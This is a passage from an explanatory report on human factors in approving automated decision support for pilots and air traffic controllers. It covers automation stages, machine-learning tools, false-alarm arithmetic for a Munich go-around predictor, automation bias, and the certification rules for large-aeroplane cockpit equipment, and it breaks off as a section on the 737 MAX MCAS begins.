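# Human factors in certifying automated decision support for pilots and air traffic controllers

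## What do these systems do, and who approves them?

Decision support tools in aviation are software that alerts, predicts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Their users include airline pilots, air traffic controllers, and the traffic managers who match the number of flights to airport and airspace capacity. Most tools in service follow rules that programmers wrote. Some newer ones use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules. The main authorities for approving these tools are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

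A warning usually affects a flight only when someone notices it and acts on it, so an approval that examined only the software would miss much of what makes a tool safe or unsafe. Human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their performance with a system, covers what such an approval would miss.

### Pilots, controllers and traffic managers

Two pilots normally fly an airliner. The captain makes the final decision and is responsible for it; the first officer is also a qualified pilot. On each leg, one of them is the pilot flying, who directs the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other, the pilot monitoring, works the radio, reads the checklists and watches for errors, including the pilot flying's. Before departure they check weather, fuel and route, then load the route into the flight management system, the computer that calculates a path for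 the autopilot to follow. In cruise they mostly supervise the flight, comparing fuel and position with the plan, answering controllers, and keeping in mind where to land if something goes wrong.

Automated tools help where that supervision might miss something. Alerting systems warn the crew of a failed pump or a drift from the flight path. A collision-avoidance system picks up radio replies from nearby aircraft, warns the crew when one is getting close and, if the two aircraft keep converging, instructs the crew to climb or descend. Choosing a new destination is slower and involves more considerations. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype from HAIKU, a European research project, that helps the crew choose based on runway length, remaining fuel and passengers' connections, but leaves them in charge. Even for simple alerts, the best design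 is still an open question. In a report published by the FAA (2024), the agency's human factors advisers called for urgent research into how alerts should direct a crew's attention.

A sector controller is responsible for one block of airspace, where aircraft are usually climbing, cruising or starting their descent. *The Area Controller*, on the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes how the controller scans the traffic aircraft by aircraft, spending a second or two on each and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. If two aircraft look likely to pass too close, the controller works out how near they will come and compares that distance with the required separation plus a small buffer. The controller then chooses a remedy, such as a new level, a turn, a more direct route or a change of speed, issues the instruction and goes back to scanning. This normally continues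 for an hour or two before a break.

Separation is the minimum distance, lateral or vertical, that controllers must keep between aircraft, and a conflict is a predicted loss of it. In the basic course for British trainees, the minimum is 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

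Two controllers usually share a sector. The executive controller talks to the aircraft, while the planner arranges with neighbouring sectors how traffic will enter and leave. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives an example in which a pilot flying at a nominal 32,000 feet wants to climb to 40,000. The planner sees another aircraft already at 40,000 feet that will leave the sector over the same point, so he or she sets 38,000 as the exit level. A third aircraft is crossing at 36,000, so the planner advises stopping the climb at 34,000 for now. Some minutes later the executive notices that the flight is climbing fast, discusses it with the planner, asks the pilot whether that rate can continue, and clears the aircraft to 38,000. The planner then gets the next sector's agreement to a direct route, and the flight reaches 40,000 feet once the aircraft are safely apart.

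Software can help at several of these steps. Conflict detection can flag the crossing aircraft, a "what-if" probe lets a controller test a new level before anyone offers it over the radio, and monitoring aids point out an aircraft that strays from its clearance. But the controller decided to let the climb continue after watching the actual rate and asking the pilot. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for the British air traffic provider NATS, go further and say that operational tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths, but none of them suggests what to do. That may be true of tools for keeping aircraft apart inside a sector, but some traffic management tools do suggest what to do, and controllers have to follow them.

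Traffic managers manage flows of aircraft. In the United States, their mission is to balance demand with capacity, according to the FAA's *Section 1. General*, part of its rules for air traffic staff. Local units monitor expected traffic and help to set the rate at which an airport can accept arrivals. A national Command Center has the final say on measures that affect more than one facility, under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*. AVweb's *The Invisible Hand* gives an example from Chicago, where the airport switches from visual to instrument approaches and must slow its arrivals while inbound aircraft are only five or ten miles apart. The approach facility can arrange for the en route centre to deliver them thirty miles apart. If the capacity shortage is expected to last several hours, the Command Center can propose a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their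 departure airports.

Time-Based Flow Management, the American metering tool, calculates when each aircraft should cross a given point. During metering, the FAA requires controllers to display the schedule and meet its times to within one minute. In Europe, a flow management position in the local control unit links the unit to a central operations centre at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that manages the network. According to *A Guide to the Network Manager Operations Centre*, the centre's software includes Computer Assisted Slot Allocation, and Pierre's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) still has an annex on that system. A slot is a take-off time for a flight that would otherwise add to an overload. A poor forecast of demand seldom endangers an aircraft directly, but does harm later by letting too much traffic into one controller's sector.

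### What a tool takes over

The word "automation" is too broad to distinguish the different things these systems do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used scheme that splits a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

Information acquisition means collecting and presenting data. The terminal radar computer described in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) does this when it merges two kinds of radar signal with the flight plan and labels each aircraft with its identity, altitude and speed. Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. The same computer does this when it projects the tracks forward. If it predicts a loss of separation, the labels blink and an alarm sounds, but the controller still has to work out how to prevent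 it.

At the decision and action selection stage, the machine proposes an action or chooses one. For example, a collision-avoidance system issues a climb or descent instruction, which the crew normally have to follow. At the action implementation stage, the machine carries out the action. In an automatic landing, the aircraft's systems fly the final approach and touchdown while the pilots stand ready to take over.

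The stages separate tools that a single ladder of automation would group together. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises one such ladder, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which runs from no automation through decision support to full automation. Conflict alerts automate much of the analysis but none of the selection, and a ladder has no obvious level for that combination. The boundaries between stages are less sharp than they look in the scheme. An alert that singles out one pair of aircraft among thirty partly decides what the controller will do next. A prototype assistant for remote towers, also from HAIKU, both selects and carries out some repetitive tasks, leaving the controller only the chance to veto them.

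The biggest change between analysis and selection is in the user's job. A controller who receives a conflict alert has a problem to solve, whereas a user who receives a solution has to check it, often in less time than it would take to work one out. Parasuraman and colleagues accordingly judged automation first by its consequences for the person (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill) and put the machine's reliability among the secondary criteria. This order makes sense if the person is supposed to catch the machine's errors, because a design that makes the person perform worse also weakens the protection against those errors.

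### Four terms from human factors

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. It depends on more than the number of aircraft. SKYbrary notes that a cruising flight that crosses no other aircraft's path may need only two radio calls in the whole sector. A tool can remove one task and add another, such as reading its output and deciding whether to believe it.

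Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the climb described above, it meant seeing the crossing aircraft, understanding that its level was in the way, and anticipating that the climb would clear it in time. A tool can supply the forecast to a user who has not done the first two steps, and who may then struggle to notice if the forecast is wrong.

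Calibrated trust means relying on a tool to the degree that it is reliable in the current situation. The *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019), written for the FAA, points out that these tools work from noisy or changing data such as weather predictions, so a rerouting tool may warrant more reliance in settled weather than when storms are building.

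Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. The absence of an alert is the harder case, since a controller who looks less carefully at two aircraft because no alarm has sounded has relied on the tool without deciding to.

### What an approval establishes

Certification is an authority's finding that a product meets the applicable requirements. "Approval" is a broader term that also covers ground tools. Either finding is only as good as the requirements and applies only to the stated use, though readers can easily take "certified" to mean more. Three questions are worth keeping separate: whether the software meets its specification, whether people can use it as intended, and whether the whole operation is safe.

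The American metering tool could meet its specification and still be difficult for controllers to use. Engineers can test the software by running recorded traffic through it and checking whether its crossing times are as accurate as the specification requires. Controllers then have to work to those times, and the FAA warns that the times can become inaccurate when an aircraft leaves the route the tool expects, when the tool miscalculates ground speed, or when traffic managers reorder the sequence. The countdown of remaining delay may then jump. A controller has to recognise the jump and, if it persists, space the affected aircraft by miles or minutes instead. Replaying recorded traffic cannot establish whether busy controllers can do this, because that depends on the people and their displays.

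The FAA's rules rightly put separation ahead of metering, but they are a poor guide to where a controller's attention will go when six aircraft are running late against a one-minute tolerance. Finding out whether metering makes the sector safer or less safe requires studying the whole operation, including the tool, the controllers, the procedures and the traffic.

Technical reliability is how consistently a tool performs its specified function. Operational safety is how well the tool, its users, their procedures and the rest of the equipment together keep the risk of an accident acceptably low. Improving reliability often improves safety, but not always. For example, executive and planner controllers watch each other's work and catch slips, although this cannot formally be part of their duties. SKYbrary calls this habit the four-eye principle. A new tool that kept both controllers busy with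 their own screens could erode the habit and still meet its specification, which would probably not mention it.

Aircraft equipment and ground equipment are approved in different ways, so a cockpit tool and a control-room tool that do much the same thing can face different examiners who ask for different evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must show EASA or the FAA that its design meets the airworthiness requirements, which for large aeroplanes include a human factors rule (CS 25.1302 in EASA's rules). Ground tools are introduced by the organisation that runs the air traffic service. In the United States that is the FAA itself; when the National Research Council described the agency in 1997, one branch operated the control centres, another bought the technology and a third certified aircraft. In Europe the service provider must satisfy its supervising authority that a change to its system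 is safe, typically with a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, also has its own process for assessing human performance.

### What machine learning changes for the user

A conventional program follows the instructions its programmers wrote, and with stable inputs it does the same thing every time. As NASA (2024) uses the term, machine learning applies statistical techniques to data to create algorithms that can generalise to unseen data without explicit programming. The behaviour of a system that learned to predict arrival times, for instance, would depend on which past flights it learned from, and its predictions may be unreliable under a new route structure or an unusual wind that those flights did not cover.

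Users can often learn the faults of a conventional tool. For example, according to SKYbrary, monitoring aids sometimes flag an aircraft as off its clearance only because the controller has not updated its label. The controller sees why and corrects the entry. But an error in a learned model may have no cause that the user can see. Two situations that look alike to an experienced controller can fall on different sides of a boundary in the model, so it may give a good answer in one and a bad answer in the other, with nothing on the screen to tell them apart.

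The reasons behind an output are also hard to inspect. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless its designers add a layer of explanation. This is a fair claim about large neural networks but not about all machine learning, since a person can read a small decision tree line by line. The same paper calls conventional code fully explainable "at least to a software analyst", but few pilots have the training to interpret that code either. With older automation, however, somebody could trace a fault to a line of code and tell users when to expect it again, while there may be nobody who can do this for a neural network.

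Whether the model stays fixed also matters. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is static once in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. Pilots and controllers get to know a tool by working with it. If it keeps changing, some of what they know goes out of date without their noticing, and so does some of the evidence the authority used to approve it. The FAA's roadmap also makes the designer and developer, not the AI, responsible for meeting the requirements. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without the person.

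The growing guidance for these tools has the same division between software and people. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which concerns the development and assurance of aeronautical equipment that uses machine learning. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the design of the FAA's own decision support tools, including those that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend how to resolve a conflict. A developer who followed only the equipment guidelines could produce sound evidence about the model but little about the controller who must decide whether to believe it.

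## Why can an accurate tool still make operations less safe?

Because most dangerous events in aviation are rare, a tool that warns of them can be right about almost every flight and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Even a tool whose warnings are usually correct carries risks, because users may act on the occasional false one or stop looking for problems the tool misses.

### The arithmetic of rare events

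A go-around is a landing that the pilots break off to climb away and try again. It is a standard manoeuvre, but if another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway, the two may climb out close together. In cloud, the tower controller may not learn of the go-around for tens of seconds, because the crew fly the aircraft first and use the radio afterwards. Some advance notice would help the controller. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) gives the European average as 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches.

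Suppose a tool warns of 80% of go-arounds (its hit rate) and gives false warnings on 1% of the approaches that end in a landing (its false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, but neither looks bad. In 10,000 approaches there will be 30 go-arounds, and the tool will warn of 24 of them. It will also give false warnings on about 100 of the 9,970 approaches that end in a landing. Controllers will therefore see about 124 warnings, of which 24, or 19%, are true.

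If b is the base rate of go-arounds, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of warnings that are true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f) = (0.003 × 0.8) / (0.003 × 0.8 + 0.997 × 0.01) ≈ 0.19

Engineers call this share the precision, and they call the hit rate recall. Because b is so small, false alarms outnumber correct ones unless f is also very small. A perfect hit rate would raise the precision only to 23%. To reach 90% precision with the hit rate still at 0.8, the developers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 3,700 landings.

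Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The hypothetical tool classifies 98.9% of approaches correctly, but a tool that never gave a warning would classify 99.7% correctly.

The precision also changes with conditions. On a gusty day with 30 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, about 71% of the warnings would be true at the same hit and false-alarm rates. A controller therefore could not learn how far to rely on such a tool from a single figure in a training manual, which is one reason calibrated trust is hard to build.

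### A real go-around predictor

SafeOPS, a European research project funded through SESAR, used machine learning to build a tool of this kind. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports the tool's results on 227,044 approaches to Munich, 646 of which ended in go-arounds. The model makes a prediction at 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles from the runway. The last three columns below apply the published rates to 10,000 approaches.

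| Distance from runway | Precision | Hit rate | True warnings | False warnings | Go-arounds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 91% | 8% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 miles | 87% | 21% | 6.0 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 2 miles | 88% | 34% | 9.7 | 1.3 | 18.7 |

The warnings are far better than the invented tool's 19%, but at 4 miles the model misses nearly four go-arounds in five. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* that they tuned the model for precision because controllers wanted to avoid nuisance alerts and worried much less about misses. The project's coordinator likewise told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that controllers would accept missed go-arounds if the predicted ones carried 90% confidence (*Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*).

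Some of the misses come from limits in the data. The model uses airport weather reports and the positions that aircraft broadcast, which it receives roughly every ten seconds. If a controller orders a go-around because the runway is blocked, the aircraft's approach gives no advance sign of it. An earlier version of the model caught 43% of go-arounds at one airport and 21% at another (Humm and Abate, 2022, *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*), so a hit rate measured at one airport is a poor guide to the rate at another.

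Humm and Abate also interviewed nine controllers, for four hours each, about how they would use such a tool. The controllers watched animations of real traffic with predictions added, because the model was not ready for live use. Most wanted to see only very likely go-arounds. They found percentages hard to interpret, and a number beside the call sign could be mistaken for part of it. They said an aircraft landing after a predicted go-around was "not a real problem". Some wanted to be able to switch the tool off if its predictions were poor.

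Yet the same interviews suggest that a false warning would change what controllers do. Controllers expected to hold back the departing aircraft even when the predicted likelihood of a go-around was 50% or less, much as they would for a near-certain one, except perhaps in good weather with similar aircraft.

The project then tested the idea in a simple human-in-the-loop simulation with five controllers, using scripted predictions instead of running the model. In cloud, one aircraft was to take off in a five-mile gap ahead of an arriving one, whose go-around route conflicted with the departure route. When there was no warning, the arriving aircraft went around just after the other lifted off. The two came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while less than 300 metres apart in height, although the rules required at least 3 miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically.

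A warning at 2 miles made no difference, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. When the warning came at 4 miles, the departing aircraft was on the runway but not yet cleared. The controllers kept it there, which blocked the runway, so they ordered the arriving aircraft to go around. The two then stayed more than 1,000 metres apart in height. When the warning came at 6 miles, the controllers kept the departing aircraft off the runway, which also preserved separation but wasted the gap.

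When the warning at 4 miles was false, the controllers could not tell, so they still sent the aircraft around, although it would have landed. The false warning caused the go-around it had predicted. Anyone who later compared predictions with outcomes would count the warning as correct unless they separated the go-arounds that controllers ordered from those that pilots chose. A developer who retrained the model on such records could build the error into the next version.

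Beller and colleagues conclude that false predictions reduced capacity without worsening the safety metrics they used. That holds for the two aircraft they simulated, but the simulation did not include a third aircraft behind them or the task of fitting the diverted aircraft back into the arrival sequence. They acknowledge that the safety results do not generalise easily and that they left human factors for later work.

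The invented tool could make an airport less safe despite its 98.9% accuracy. It would give the false warning at 4 miles 100 times in 10,000 approaches, compared with about once at the precision SafeOPS reported. If a departing aircraft were on the runway each time and controllers reacted as these five did, they would turn 100 landings into go-arounds, in traffic that would otherwise have had 30 go-arounds.

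A similar threshold applies to the controllers' workload. A true warning at 4 miles saved them two coordinating actions, such as instructions to a pilot or calls to another controller, and a false one added one. A tool therefore reduces the number of these actions only if more than a third of its warnings are true. SafeOPS easily exceeds that share and the invented tool does not, though a count of actions is a crude measure of workload.

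### Do false alerts make people ignore true ones?

A common worry is that people who hear too many false alarms stop responding to real ones, the "cry wolf" effect. Control rooms are a good place to look for this effect because controllers have long worked with conflict alerts that are often false. Humm and Abate explain that some alerting software extends each aircraft's path in a straight line. If one aircraft is climbing towards another but will level off below it, the software may raise an alarm even though the controller has planned the manoeuvre.

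Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated from American field data that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 44% in terminal facilities were nuisance alerts. For en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%. An earlier study of American en-route, approach and tower facilities, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

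Ignoring an alert that needs no action is the right response, so this does not prove that controllers had stopped paying attention to alerts. The estimate of nuisance alerts was also based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it cannot show whether they missed alerts that mattered. Finding that out requires first sorting the true alerts from the false ones.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they established whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation. Of the alerts, 47% were false, which is a share of alerts rather than the false-alarm rate given by the formula above. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored true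 alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence because it comes from working controllers and real traffic. But the study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. Radar tracks also don't show why an aircraft turned, so some of the apparent responses to alerts may have been manoeuvres that the controller had planned anyway.

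The early responses probably explain much of the result. The controllers were already watching the traffic, so the alert was a second source of information. This may not carry over to a tool like the one in SafeOPS. A controller can judge from two converging tracks whether a conflict alert makes sense, but it is much harder to judge from a radar screen whether a crew will abandon their landing in a minute or so.

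In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a tracking task while monitoring a traffic display with an imperfect alert. They complied less as false alerts became more common. Even so, the results favoured a system with four false alarms for every miss, because systems prone to misses appeared to impair performance.

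The SafeOPS controllers asked for the opposite, but the two preferences need not conflict. A false alert matters little if the user only has to glance at it, but one at 4 miles from the runway can cause an extra go-around. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how users respond to warnings, which a model's developer cannot learn from test data.

There must also be a limit to how many false alerts people can tolerate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system for West African upper airspace over eleven months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. A controller who dismissed every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time. The American result came from facilities where about half the alerts were true, so it gives no reason to think that controllers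 would still respond properly to the other two.

### Errors of omission and commission

SafeOPS treated a go-around that the tool fails to predict as equivalent to having no tool, because the controller is surprised either way. This is true only if controllers watch as carefully with the tool as they did without it, and research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt that they do.

In an error of omission, a user misses a problem or fails to act on it because the tool gave no alert. In an error of commission, a user follows a wrong output even though other evidence contradicts it or fails to support it.

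In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automation occasionally failed without an alert, for example by not carrying out a clearance that the crew had loaded, and pilots missed roughly half of these failures. The experimenters also triggered a false engine-fire message that the other engine indications did not support, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine. Yet the pilots had answered in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Some pilots later remembered supporting indications that had never appeared.

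In the experiment, telling pilots they would be more or less accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Every pilot had the automated aids, so the results cannot show how they would have done without them. A fire warning is also an unusual case, because pilots are trained to act on one quickly.

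The gap between what the pilots said and what they did matters for SafeOPS, whose *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* rates overconfidence in the predictions as "highly unlikely". For that assessment, SafeOPS's panel of controllers judged how the tool would affect their work. Controllers know a great deal about how they handle a go-around, but they are less able to predict how their attention will change after a year with a tool that is usually right.

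In this case, controllers would have little reason to rely on the absence of a warning. At 4 miles, an aircraft without one still has about a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of going around, compared with 2.8 in 1,000 for all approaches. But controllers would see most of the warnings come true, and because misses are easy to forget, they could naturally conclude that the tool is good at spotting go-arounds. Any tool with high precision and a low hit rate can mislead its users in this way.

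Metzger and Parasuraman tested the same problem with experienced controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). They simulated airspace in which pilots had more freedom to choose their routes, and gave the controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts. When the aid was accurate, it improved performance and reduced workload. When it was inaccurate, controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. This experiment included a manual condition, which the engine-fire experiment lacked, so it is better evidence that the aid itself made people miss something.

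Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much worse its users become at detecting conflicts themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that controllers working alone detect 95% of conflicts and an aid detects 90%. If the two failed independently, together they would miss only 0.5% (5% of 10%). But if controllers using the aid catch only half of the conflicts it misses, the pair will detect 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, which is 95%, the same as with no aid. If the aid detected only 80%, the total would fall to 90%. Whoever approves a tool therefore cannot multiply its failure rate by a person's failure rate as if the two were independent.

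The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society says in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* that people tend to start from an AI system's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it. A user who does this is a weaker check on the tool than one who forms an opinion first. The society adds that users often do not know which situations a model's training covered, so they may not realise when they need to compensate for the model.

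### Does more automation make failures worse?

The more of a task a tool does, the worse its users might become at handling its failures. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues examined this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage.

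More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, with lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which changes the user's job from solving the problem to checking a solution.

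If this holds, designers would need stronger evidence about failures for a tool that recommends a turn than for one that highlights the conflict. Routine trials would also favour the more automated design, because its disadvantages appear only when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that these results apply to real work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their research with professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, where the predicted trade-off did not appear. They objected that much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simplified laboratory tasks. A professional crew has procedures, training, colleagues and several independent displays, any of which might help it catch a failure that a volunteer at a single screen would miss.

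Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied by conceding an "Absence of DOA Effect" (DOA is degree of automation) but claiming there was "No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect", as their paper's title puts it. The distinction is fair. To show that automation does not make failures worse, an experiment has to include failures that the more automated system would make harder to handle. Realistic simulations also tend to use few crews and vary a lot from run to run, so a real effect can be hard to detect.

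Neither side's evidence settles the question for aviation. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that an effect found in simple tasks may shrink or vanish in a working control room, so nobody should treat the meta-analysis as a forecast for a particular tool. But Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers on an air traffic task and still found that performance suffered when the aid failed. It is therefore safer to test each tool for this effect.

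HFES recommends something similar. For safety-critical uses, it wants developers to show that people using the AI are at least as safe as people working manually, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not. In the trial, representative users should have to detect the AI's failures and take over in the time available, with allowance for distraction and low vigilance.

For a go-around predictor, such a trial would have to include go-arounds that the tool missed after controllers had become used to it. This is hard to arrange because, at 30 arrivals an hour and 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, a controller would see one about every eleven hours. Beller and colleagues judged a study with a realistic mix of landings and go-arounds infeasible with the few controllers they had. Adding more go-arounds to each session would make the trial feasible, but controllers who expect one every few minutes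 are likely to watch for it, whatever the tool shows.

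## How does aircraft certification test the pilot's part, and where did it fail?

When cockpit equipment fails, the pilots are often the last protection against an accident. The manufacturer therefore has to predict what they will do, and the authority has to decide whether to accept that prediction. Four airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes cover most of this work. EASA and the FAA use the same numbers for them, but the wording differs in places.

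### Four rules about the crew

The human factors rule, 25.1302, applies to equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. EASA adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013, and it remains in the American regulations in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, current to August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, its purpose is to reduce the errors that a design helps to cause and to let pilots detect and manage those they still make. The European text, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has four requirements:

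- The pilots have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- The controls and information are clear, are within reach when the pilots need them, and show the effects of the pilots' actions where safety depends on knowing them.
- The equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously, and lets the pilots intervene.
- As far as practicable, the pilots can manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service.

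The last requirement is based on the view that trained pilots with well-designed equipment will still make mistakes. It does not cover slips in flying by hand, and the American version also excludes malicious or reckless acts and acts under duress. In both systems the manufacturer may assume that the pilots have been trained on the equipment, but EASA is wary of relying on that assumption. It says that authorities in the past accepted designs known to contribute to error because training or procedures would supposedly make up for them, and that this was often inappropriate.

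Equipment failures come under 25.1309. The manufacturer lists what can go wrong with a system, rates the severity of each result, and shows that the more severe results are correspondingly less likely. Engineers generally use this scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
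| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too burdened to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

A failure's severity rating often depends on the pilots' expected response. If engineers assume that the crew will notice a failure and correct it in time, they can rate it as major even if it would destroy the aircraft without a response. This is called taking credit for crew action. The lower rating permits a higher failure rate, so designers may need fewer sensors or less monitoring.

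Suppose a failure occurs λ times per flight hour, and a crew mishandles it with probability p, causing a crash. The crash rate is then λp. A failure that only just meets the limit for a major condition has λ = 10⁻⁵, so keeping the crash rate to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires p to be no more than 10⁻⁴. The rule does not require this calculation, and engineers seldom have the data for it. But anyone who rates such a failure as major is assuming that at most about one crew in 10,000 will mishandle it.

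The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond appropriately. The guidance allowed this partly because manufacturers also had to show that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors.

Alerts have their own rule, 25.1322. An alert must give the crew enough information to identify the abnormal condition and work out what to do, if anything. It must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together. The version that took effect in 1977 covered only coloured lights and, as the FAA later acknowledged, did not address how to prioritise simultaneous alerts.

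Finally, 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew is sufficient for safe operation, considering each person's workload and how easily they can reach and work the controls. Appendix D to the regulations sets out the criteria, which cover six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that affect workload, such as the urgency of procedures, the effort of diagnosing a malfunction and the possibility that one pilot becomes incapacitated. There is no numerical limit on workload, so the finding depends partly on which workload scales and comparisons the evaluators use.

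A new tool can raise issues under several of these rules at once. For example, a tool that proposes a diversion might be clear on its own screen but distract the crew from an alert, or give them something else to check when they are busiest.

### From a list of tasks to a finding of compliance

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) describes a method for complying with 25.1302. It is an advisory circular, so manufacturers may propose another method. EASA's guidance follows nearly the same steps. The example here uses HAIKU's prototype for choosing a new destination, but the trial is invented.

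The applicant (the company seeking approval) starts by listing the systems the crew interacts with and relating each system's intended function to the crew's tasks. To divert, the crew has to notice that the destination is no longer suitable, compare the alternatives, agree on one, tell the controllers and load the new route. The applicant should also include the task of checking the tool's proposal.

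The applicant and the authority next agree on which features need extra scrutiny, based on their novelty, complexity and integration. A feature is novel if it uses new technology in a new way, needs different procedures, changes how pilots interact with a system, or gives an existing system a new use that changes pilots' tasks or responsibilities. Complexity means complexity for the pilot, such as the number of items on a display or a knob with several modes. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on one another. The diversion tool is highly novel, complex and integrated, because it changes how the crew reaches a decision, weighs many factors, and takes fuel and weather data from elsewhere. A novel but simple feature usually needs less scrutiny than one that is both novel and complex.

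The applicant then works out which requirements apply to each feature and enters them in a matrix with a proposed way of showing compliance. For the list of candidate airports, the entries might include the requirements that information be clear and unambiguous and that pilots be able to manage their errors.

The method depends on the earlier judgements. For a familiar display, showing that the design resembles one already in service may be enough. More novel, complex or integrated features need stronger evidence, which can come from analysis, mock-ups, simulator sessions or flight tests. Pilots would need to try the diversion tool in a realistic simulator. Applicants receive certification credit, as both agencies call it, when the authority agrees beforehand to count such a trial towards the finding. Both agencies also encourage applicants to involve them early, before spending heavily on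 a design that may not comply.

Suppose three of ten crews choose an airport based on an hour-old weather report because the screen ranks the airports without showing the age of the data. The evaluators would record what each crew did, whether it noticed the error, whether it recovered, and what the error could have led to. The applicant might then exclude old reports to prevent the error, display their age to make it easier to catch, or show that a crew could safely reverse the choice. If the applicant changed the design, it would need to check the new version with crews, since a fix can introduce new errors. Training pilots to look up the age of every report would be a weak remedy, for the reason EASA gives.

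This method is sensible, but it leaves much to judgement because the rule sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of crews. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds that most existing human factors assurance was not designed for AI that shares tasks with people. A more basic weakness is that the later steps cover only what the applicant lists at the start, and the applicant is usually the first to decide what counts as novel.

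### The response that Boeing assumed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was automatic flight control, not decision support, because it moved a control surface without the pilot's agreement. It is relevant here because Boeing assumed a particular pilot response when it rated the hazard of a malfunction, and manufacturers of alerting or advisory tools have to make the same kind of assumption.

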